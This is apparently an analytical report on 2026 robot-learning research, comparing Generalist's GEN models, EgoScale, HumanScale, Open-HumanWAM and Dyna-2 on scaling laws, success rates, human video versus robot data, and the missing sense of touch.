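L is the error after post-training, and D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded movements. D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits to its measurements for each set of tasks. The exponent α determines how fast the error falls as D grows, but Generalist doesn't give its value in the announcement.

If α is 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2 to the power of −0.1, which is 0.933. An error of 0.0030, close to the values Generalist reports, would fall to 0.0028, and doubling the data again would bring it to 0.0026. Each doubling cuts the error by 7%, but the first requires 270,000 more hours of data and the second 540,000.

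| Assumed α | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.2 | 13% | 32 times as much |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |

The claim that data is no longer the limit therefore depends heavily on the value of α. If α is 0.5, Generalist could halve its error by collecting about a million hours of data. If α is 0.1, it would need more than 270 million hours, which would take about 500 years to collect at 10,000 hours a week.

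A different team's results look more like the top row. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares versions of the world-action model of the same name, trained on between 300 and 30,000 hours of data. On unfamiliar manipulation tests without further training, success rose from 17.1% to 44.1%. The failure rate fell by about a third as the data grew a hundredfold, or by roughly 6% per doubling. This is only a rough guide, because failure rates and prediction errors are different measures and the versions didn't all get the same amount of computing. Success was still rising at 30,000 hours, but no version closed a zip in 240 trials.

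Generalist's formula also can't hold forever, because its predicted error would approach zero with enough data. Two people folding the same shirt will move differently, and no amount of data would let a model predict exactly how the next person will move, so some error will always remain.

Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from three outside firms and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. On dexterous tasks, the error with the worst dataset was about 5% higher than with the best. If α is 0.1, a company would need nearly 60% more data to reduce error as much by adding volume alone.

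### Why a lower error doesn't guarantee better work

A model can have a lower prediction error and still be worse at the job. Suppose half the people in the recordings grasp a box 10 centimetres to the left of its centre and half grasp it 10 centimetres to the right. A model that always predicts the centre is off by 10 centimetres every time, so its average squared error is 100 square centimetres. A model that always predicts the left side is right half the time and off by 20 centimetres the other half, so its average is 200. The second model has twice the error but grasps the box where people do, while the first grasps the centre, where the lid may be slippery.

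Generalist therefore also uses a second measure, which penalises a model for movements that nobody in the recordings made. When it combined two datasets from one firm, the prediction error was higher than with either dataset alone, but the second measure improved.

Prediction tests also don't measure the consequences of mistakes. The model gets the next picture from the recording even if its last prediction was wrong, whereas a real robot has to continue from wherever its mistake left it. Generalist's newest model outputs 100 movements a second, so a 12-second task takes 1,200 movements, each of which depends on the ones before.

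Training on many kinds of task does not guarantee precision either. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that generalising and being precise are largely separate abilities. For example, a robot trained on varied data can learn to recognise a plug in any kitchen but still miss the socket by two millimetres.

So the model has to be tested on real robots. Generalist tested GEN-0 this way, with judges who didn't know which model they were watching. More pretraining led to more successes even when the model had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task-specific data. That requirement still left a customer with one job to automate seriously short of data.

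### GEN-1: 99% after an hour of robot data

Generalist had half a million hours of recordings when it introduced GEN-1 in April 2026. It reports that GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The model had to learn both the task and how to control the robot from that hour, because its pretraining included no robot data.

| Task | Longest reported run without a person stepping in | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
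|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | over 200 | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | | | |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | | | |
| Sorting car parts into kits | over an hour | | | |

The best evidence for the value of the data is the difference between the two GEN-0 columns, where pretraining raised average success from 19% to 64%. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 is harder to attribute, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, a better training method, and practice at the tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. Its dataset was less than twice the size of GEN-0's. With an α of 0.1, that increase would lower the prediction error by about 6%, which probably can't explain a fall in failures from 36% to 1%.

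Generalist reports three success rates for GEN-1 but doesn't say how many trials they are based on. The long runs provide some evidence of reliability. A robot that failed 1.5% of the time would complete 200 boxes in a row only about one time in 20, so the true failure rate for boxes is probably lower than 1.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate for blocks is probably below 0.2%. Both estimates assume that Generalist didn't pick its best runs out of many. A run "without intervention" may also include boxes that the robot dropped and picked up again.

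GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for both GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0. It packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Reinforcement learning made it faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out that box folding is the only task on which Generalist clearly beat another company. Generalist folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but Physical Intelligence has folded varied laundry in a home that its robot had never seen, which is probably more impressive. The newsletter also asks how many tasks Generalist tried before it found the ones it reported. The company admits that not all of them reached 99%, and its results are much stronger if most did than if only one in five did.

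### What 99% means on a production line

At a 99% success rate and 12.1 seconds a box, GEN-1 would fold about 300 boxes an hour and spoil about three of them. That is tolerable if the next worker can throw a bad box away. If each spoiled box jams the line and takes a minute to clear, one attendant could look after at most 20 robots.

Jobs with several steps are much harder. If a robot has to complete ten steps in a row and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

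| Success at each step | Success at ten steps in a row | Failed jobs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1% | 988 |
| 99% | 90% | 96 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 1 |

So each step of a ten-step job must succeed 99.9% of the time for the whole job to be as reliable as GEN-1's box folding, which means cutting failures by another factor of ten. This assumes that one failed step ruins the job. A robot that detects its mistake and tries again can do much better. If each attempt has a 99% chance of success and the robot can always retry once, a step fails only once in 10,000 times.

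This is why Generalist emphasises what it calls improvisation. When a washer slips in GEN-1's gripper, the robot may put it down and grasp it again, or use its other hand. In a demonstration that Forbes describes, a toy got stuck halfway into a plastic bag, and the robot lifted the bag with its other arm and shook it until the toy slid in. Generalist concedes that such behaviour can also be a liability. For example, shaking a bag of glass bottles could break them.

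### GEN-1.5: learning from one demonstration

The company's next model, GEN-1.5, came out in August 2026 and was still its newest in early November. It can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Its memory holds 30 seconds of pictures and movements. An engineer puts the demonstration into that memory, live pictures fill the rest, and the model then does the same thing. This is similar to pasting an example of what you want into a chatbot's prompt.

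Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83% after a very brief round of training on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Hugging Face's robot needed over a thousand demonstrations to fold T-shirts well, but folding a T-shirt takes much longer than opening a jar.

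After five minutes of demonstrations showing how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot could also do this with a banana. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched its recordings and found nobody using a dustpan that way.

The demonstration can even come from a simulator, although simulators usually model contact with some error. GEN-1.5 seems to use the simulated demonstration mainly to identify the task, and to rely on its pretraining to handle the real object.

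These results complicate the argument over whether robots lack data or good models. The robot needed very little new data to learn a task in 12 seconds, but only after more than eight months of pretraining on one of the world's largest collections of manual work. Generalist says it did nothing special to teach the model to learn this quickly, so the large dataset seems to have reduced the amount of data needed for each new task. If that continues, the amount of data a particular factory job requires will matter less, but model makers will still need enormous amounts.

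At a 59% success rate, the robot isn't ready for work, because it would complete two tasks in a row only about a third of the time. Generalist also says that skills learned from one demonstration break down more easily than those it trains in the usual way. To get from 59% to 99%, a customer would need to collect more data and train the model further.

### How much of this carries over to humanoids

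Generalist has obtained most of its results with two-finger grippers on arms fixed to a table or frame. Unlike a fixed arm's base, a humanoid's shoulders move whenever it shifts its weight, so the robot has to correct for its own sway while it inserts a phone into a case. It also has to walk to the table and stop within reach. None of the published GEN-1 tests measures either skill.

Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* describes a small step in that direction. In March 2026, GEN-0 controlled two arms on a wheeled base to pack boxes at an Nvidia conference throughout opening hours. The company had received the robot only days earlier and used no data from the exhibition hall. This is good evidence that the model adapts quickly to a new machine, though the announcement gives no success rate.

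Hands are another difference. In July, Generalist extended GEN-1 to about 9,000 variations of grippers and tools, including a five-finger hand. *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* compares the role of two-finger grippers in the company's data to that of English in language models, so five-finger hands presumably account for a small part of the half-million hours. The post shows that one model can control such a hand, but doesn't report how reliably.

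The results are still somewhat encouraging for humanoid makers. People lean, turn and walk around while wearing data hands, so the recordings already cover work in places built for human bodies. A humanoid with the same grippers could in principle use a model trained on these recordings, with separate software for its legs.

But as such models improve, factories have less need for humanoids. If a pair of ordinary arms can learn a new job from an hour of data, the owner can switch them from handling boxes to handling phones without paying for legs. Generalist thinks limiting robots to five-fingered hands would be "a failure of imagination". Humanoids would then have an advantage mostly in homes and in jobs that require moving between several workplaces.

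### Customers and money

Generalist says GEN-1 makes a broad range of tasks commercially viable, and it has offered the model to early partners since April. It has not named any customers or given revenue figures in its announcements. Sacra describes Generalist's buyers as manufacturers and logistics companies, and thinks they probably pay for pilots first and deployments later. Generalist rebuilds the customer's task in its own workshop, adapts the model to the customer's parts, and tests it before installing anything.

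A customer still has to get the installation through safety certification, maintain the arms and connect them to the rest of the line. A better model doesn't remove any of this work. Sacra sees a risk that pilots will take too long to become regular business.

Generalist says in its June 2026 funding announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, that data from real businesses is beginning to improve its models. This is the flywheel that Goldberg recommends. But Ambi Robotics started it with parcel sorters that customers were already paying for, while Generalist has so far relied on investors and on people it recruits to record data. Generalist hasn't said how many hours of its data come from customers.

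Generalist's valuation has still risen rapidly. The company was worth $440 million in 2025. In June 2026 it raised $400 million at a post-money valuation of $2 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm joined it, according to Dotson's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026). By late August the company had raised about $198 million more at a higher valuation, according to 凤凰网's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026).

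## EgoScale and later experiments on learning from video of people

Generalist's method requires people to wear sensors on their hands. A head-mounted camera is simpler. The parts for one open design with two cameras and motion sensors cost under $200, according to the newsletter topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. If video of people working could replace recordings made on robots, companies could collect training data for little more than the wearers' wages.

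In February 2026, researchers at Nvidia and two American universities published *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an early large test of whether robots with fingered hands can learn from video of people.

### From a video to finger joints

A video of someone twisting the cap off a bottle contains no joint angles, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them. The camera is on the person's head, so a still hand appears to move whenever the person looks around. To correct for this, software first works out the camera's path through the room. It then locates 21 points on each hand in every frame, 30 times a second, and combines them with the camera's path to get the wrist's real path.

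For the robot's arm, the training target is how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short sequence. "Four centimetres left and a quarter turn" means the same for a person and a robot, however long their arms are. For the fingers, a program calculates which angles of a robot hand's 22 joints best match the 21 points without bending any joint too far. These steps turn a video of a person into a list of estimated robot movements.

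These estimates contain many errors. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that objects hide the fingers, depth is hard to estimate from a single camera, and mistakes in tracking the camera make the paths drift. Zheng and colleagues accepted the errors and relied on a large amount of video, using 20,854 hours from nearly 10,000 scenes, including homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops.

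### Four hours of robot recordings

In the first stage of training, a vision-language-action model learned to predict the estimated movements from the pictures and a description of the task.

The second stage, which Zheng and colleagues call mid-training, taught the model how a human hand corresponds to the robot's. People did 344 tabletop tasks, and an operator teleoperated the robot through the same tasks. Cameras recorded both from matching viewpoints, and the people wore gloves that measured their finger poses directly. This stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings.

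The last stage, post-training, used 100 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks and 20 for a fifth, easier one, or 420 in total. If each took a minute, the robot recordings from all stages came to about 11 hours. The model trained on nearly 2,000 times as much human video, which replaced most but not all of the robot data.

### Cards, tongs and a syringe

The robot was a humanoid on wheels whose base and torso stayed still during the tests. It had to roll up a T-shirt, slide one card off a deck and sort it by colour, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps, and move liquid between two tubes with a syringe. Zheng and colleagues trained each version of the model twice and usually tested each copy 10 times per task, which gave each version 20 trials per task.

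With all three stages, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining. Training on video alone worked better on most tasks than training on the matched recordings alone, even though the video had no connection to the robot or its workplace.

Combining both stages helped most when robot demonstrations were scarce. After one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded a shirt with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%. Versions that skipped either of the first two stages failed.

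The training also helped a robot with a very different hand. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Unitree's G1 humanoid, which had three-fingered hands with seven joints each. They added some G1 recordings to the middle stage of training and used a separate controller for the legs. Success rose by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks, putting a pen in a bin and putting plates in a rack. This matters to humanoid makers because they often redesign their robots' hands, and a new design might otherwise make years of recordings useless.

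### The log-linear law

To see what more video is worth, Zheng and colleagues pretrained versions of the model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and tested them on 2,000 videos they had left out of the training. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted hand movements and the estimated ones. It fitted this formula almost perfectly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the error, D is the amount of video, and ln is the natural logarithm. The paper gives D in hours, but 20,000 hours would then produce a negative error, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

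In this log-linear relationship, each doubling of the video reduces the error by the same amount, about 0.002, whereas in Generalist's law each doubling reduces it by the same percentage. The log-linear relationship must break down at some point, because it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours.

The real robot improved along with the predictions. Even without the middle stage, its average score for task completion, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000, or about 0.09 each time the amount of video doubled. At that rate, the robot would complete every task after roughly 170,000 hours, but later experiments with more video than that suggest this is far too optimistic.

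### Human and robot data, hour for hour

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether an hour of human video is more or less useful than an hour of teleoperation, which EgoScale doesn't show. The researchers pretrained one copy of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then post-trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks.

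On new recordings of those 15 tasks, the two copies made similar prediction errors, 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot data. On 25 unfamiliar tasks, the error was 20% lower with human video (0.0204 against 0.0254). Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours did not consistently reduce the error on these tasks. The researchers think this is because teleoperated robots mostly repeat scripted tasks in a few laboratories, while the people in the videos do many different things in homes, workshops and kitchens.

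The abstract of *HumanScale* reports larger gains, including success rates on a real robot that were 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher than those of a model with no such pretraining. That model succeeded in 40% of trials with familiar objects and none with new ones, while the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% and 90%, respectively. The researchers didn't run the robot-pretrained copy in these trials, so the trials can't show which kind of data is better for real work.

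In November, much the same group published *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares success rates as well as prediction errors, though only in simulation. A simulated two-armed robot learned 50 tasks from demonstrations in a plain scene and was then tested on them against new backgrounds. It succeeded in 52.3% of trials after 5,000 hours of human video and 45.6% after 5,000 hours of robot recordings. With only 100 hours of either, robot data gave slightly better results.

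The two studies got different results from adding more robot data. In HumanScale, it barely helped with unfamiliar tasks, while in Open-HumanWAM it ranked second by a fairly small margin. This is probably because HumanScale tested its robot on new tasks, while Open-HumanWAM used familiar tasks in new surroundings, where the robot could still use what it had learned about each task.

Comparing the data by the hour also favours human video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. In HumanScale, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, while 100 hours of teleoperation contained only about 8,000. Open-HumanWAM found that 1,000 hours of human video did slightly better than 5,000 hours of robot data (48.2% against 45.6% with new backgrounds). If its recordings had a similar ratio, the two datasets held roughly the same number of sequences. Much of human video's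 advantage may therefore come from speed, and one human sequence may improve the model only slightly more than one robot sequence. Human video is still much better value for a company that pays by the hour.

### Dyna-2 and a million hours

Dyna Robotics (2026) announced Dyna-2 in August, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video and no robot footage. The company also pretrained versions on less video, adapted each to 14 tasks with robot data, and scored the results.

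| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The lockbox result makes the company's claim that performance improves smoothly and doesn't level off less convincing. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox added about 6.4 of the 8 points that the average gained between 100,000 and a million hours. The other 13 tasks would have improved by less than 2 points each on average, despite ten times as much video. It is valuable when a task suddenly starts to work, but nobody could have predicted this jump from the three earlier versions.

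According to the announcement, success in high-precision manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to 80–90%, but topicqueue points out that this describes a single task. At a new customer's site, 87% of Dyna-2's work passed the quality check, compared with 46% for the company's previous model. Dyna Robotics says the two models had matched training data in its comparisons, so the improvement is evidence for the new design more than for a million hours of video. Dyna Robotics designed and scored the tests itself and has not released the model.

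Dyna Robotics describes its method as training on "video data alone", but its researchers also estimated hand movements from the footage, as EgoScale's did. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that a simulated robot succeeded in 13.0% of trials with new backgrounds after pretraining on 1,000 hours of plain video, and in 34.8% when half of that video came with estimated hand movements. So even rough estimates of movement, which Goldberg considered too noisy to learn from, more than doubled the success rate.

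Another group, at the Chinese retailer JD, also found no levelling-off, but its largest version used only 53,000 hours of human video.

### What 50,000 hours did for success rates

Open-HumanWAM's own test of data volume is easier to check because its data and code are public. Open-HumanWAM pretrained models on up to 50,000 hours of video and gave each model the same 50 robot demonstrations for each of the 50 simulated tasks. Every figure in the table comes from 2,500 trials.

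| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the same plain scene as the demonstrations, success stayed between 87% and 89% throughout, so the video helped only when something had changed. A robot maker would hope for this result, because customers' kitchens differ from its laboratory.

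The success rate also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of video. In the hardest condition, each tenfold increase in video added about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a company would need more than 40 billion hours of video, or about five million years, to reach 90%.

Better training methods raised success far more. Starting again from 50,000 hours of video, the researchers gave the robot wrist cameras, added a middle stage of training on human video from wrist cameras, and doubled the length of post-training. Success in the hardest condition rose to 68.9%. It reached 84.6% in a further version that added robot recordings to the pretraining and gave the model a picture of the desired result. This somewhat supports Wang Xingxing's view that the models are a bigger problem than the amount of data, though part of the last increase presumably came from the robot data.

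Pretraining on human video also reduced the number of teleoperated robot demonstrations needed. In tests with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better after five demonstrations per task than an unpretrained model did after 50, although the unpretrained model's result was poor.

The benefit carried over to a real robot with two arms. *Open-HumanWAM* tested it on stacking paper cups, folding a towel, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk, with 10 trials per task in each condition. Pretraining on human video raised the success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% in the original surroundings. When the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, the model without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 trials and the pretrained model in 27. That is a large improvement, but a customer's robot would still fail about a third of the time after such changes.

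Results were much worse without demonstrations of the task. A model pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded in 20.0% of trials across 20 real tasks. Adding three times as much human video raised the success rate to 30.5%.

### Variety against volume

Companies that collect video have to choose between filming more hours of the same activities and sending cameras to new places. Open-HumanWAM built two series of datasets to compare these approaches. In the first, 100 hours of video covered 62 tasks in 222 scenes, and the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours. In the second, even the smallest dataset covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes, and extra hours only added more examples of the same tasks and scenes. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours.

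The researchers emphasise that success rose more steeply in the first series, by an extra 4.7 percentage points per tenfold increase with new backgrounds. They conclude that companies should increase hours and variety together. But the lines for the two series end at the same point, so the first is steeper only because it starts lower. The narrow 100 hours did worse than the broad 100 hours, by about 8 points according to the fitted lines. A company with a small budget should therefore film as many different tasks as it can from the start, even if it gets only a few minutes of each.

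Yuan and colleagues also found in *EgoStudy* that pretraining on a single source of human video led to errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as pretraining on a similar amount from several sources. The effect of variety is probably smaller than this because, as they note, the robot data in the two conditions also differed.

These findings suggest that Figure's phone app, which has users in many countries, collects a more useful kind of data than a thousand hours from one factory line, if Figure can estimate the hand movements well enough.

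### Wrists improve more than fingers

Most of these experiments report a single error for the whole movement. Yuan and colleagues measured the errors in wrist position, wrist rotation, and fingertip pose separately on robot recordings. They kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours.

With all the video, the error in wrist position was about 20% lower on recordings from a real robot and 10–15% lower in simulated kitchens. The errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated poses obscure small finger movements but not large arm movements.

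The effect on simulated tasks was small. Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes, which could partly be luck.

This seems to contradict EgoScale, whose robot got better at sorting cards and other tasks that depend on the fingers. One likely reason is that EgoStudy used less video. Its largest pool was less than a tenth the size of EgoScale's, and EgoScale's robot performed poorly when trained on 1,000 hours of video.

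The studies also represented fingers differently. Yuan and colleagues used the pose of each fingertip, while Zheng and colleagues converted the pose of the whole hand into joint angles. When Zheng and colleagues tried fingertip poses, small errors often produced impossible finger positions and the robot lost its grip. Leaving out the fingers was worse, because the robot held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

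But EgoScale doesn't fully refute the finding either. Its log-linear law combines wrist and finger errors in one number, so better wrist prediction could account for much of the fall in error. The robot also had demonstrations of every task and may have learned some of the finger movements from them.

### The objection from touch

Rodney Brooks thinks video leaves out the most important information, which is what the person feels by touch. In his September 2025 essay, he argues that speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots succeeded partly because engineers had already developed good ways to record and store sound, pictures and text so that people could hear, see or read things at a distance. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch, so a model that learns from hand videos gets only part of the information the person was using.

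Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 pressure receptors in the skin of the human palm and fingers, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand.

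Better cameras won't make it possible to measure grip force from video. If fingertips are as soft as those in the earlier glass example, gripping with 6 newtons instead of 5 compresses them by only another tenth of a millimetre, far too little for software to detect in video from a camera worn on the forehead. Wang and colleagues agree that images alone can't fully determine contact forces.

Even so, EgoScale's robot separated cards and pushed a syringe plunger using only cameras and the positions of its own joints. It probably learned how hard to press from the teleoperated demonstrations. An operator who sees an object slip closes the robot's fingers a little further, and the recorded command includes the extra squeeze. This would help explain why a few hours of robot data made such a difference after 20,000 hours of video.

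Brooks's own example also shows that touch isn't strictly necessary, since the woman did light the match. Many household and factory tasks are easier than lighting a match. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that folding towels needs only pinching grips and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. Hugging Face's robot had no sense of touch and folded shirts with 90% success.

But speed matters to customers. At a quarter of human speed, a Digit v5 working two shifts a day wouldn't save enough in wages to cover even its software and maintenance. So robots without touch may be able to do most delicate jobs long before anyone wants to pay for the work.

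Brooks goes further and predicts that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. The experiments of 2026 make that look too pessimistic about what robots can learn to do, though none of them tested whether the work would be profitable. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

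### Recording touch

Gloves can record more than video, and some record touch, but the gloves in EgoScale measured finger pose but not pressure.

Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a device that records touch, which Brooks describes as a step in the right direction. The wearer puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot's finger bends too, and the robot's hand rather than the wearer's touches the object. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact, while the wearer feels some of the force through the glove's joints.

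Recording touch with the robot hand's own sensors avoids having to translate from human skin to robot sensors. Each hour of recording costs more than video, however, because every wearer needs a robot hand. If the maker later changes the sensors, the old recordings may not match the new hand's readings. Changing a camera causes much less trouble because the new pictures look roughly like the old ones.

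Some robot models now include touch. *Open-HumanWAM* mentions Being-H0.8, which learns to predict both pictures and touch, and topicqueue reports that another, N₀, has been released for non-commercial use. But EgoScale, HumanScale, Dyna-2, Open-HumanWAM and EgoStudy all learned without touch readings, so they can't show how much touch would add. The obvious next experiment is to pretrain the same model on the same tasks with and without touch readings, which would probably be more informative than adding another million hours of video.

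### Which data is scarce?

Hours of video are no longer scarce. In November 2026, Figure's app was collecting about 117,000 hours a day, enough to match Dyna-2's million hours in nine days. Much of this footage will be useless. Yuan and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their 18,000 hours after filtering, but if Figure kept the same share, it would still have a million usable hours in three months. Varied video with good estimates of hand movement is harder to get, but getting it mostly requires money and software.

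Recordings of failure and recovery are scarcer. People hardly ever make a robot's typical mistakes, such as closing a gripper 2 centimetres to the left of a cup because a camera is slightly out of place, so a company has to let robots try and fail to record those. Video of people does show some failures, such as dropped objects, and Dyna-2 can recover when something disturbs it while it chops food or clears a table. The shortage matters most for jobs that robots can already almost do, where the remaining failures put customers off. It should ease as more robots go to work, as Goldberg hopes.

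Data on contact forces is the scarcest kind. Ordinary video doesn't record these forces, so collecting more of it won't help, and neither EgoScale nor any of the later experiments had a large collection of force data to train on. A robot can fold towels or carry totes without such data, but it probably needs it to strike a match, fasten a small button or push a plug into a tight socket. Those are the jobs for which a humanoid's expensive five-fingered hands would make the most sense.
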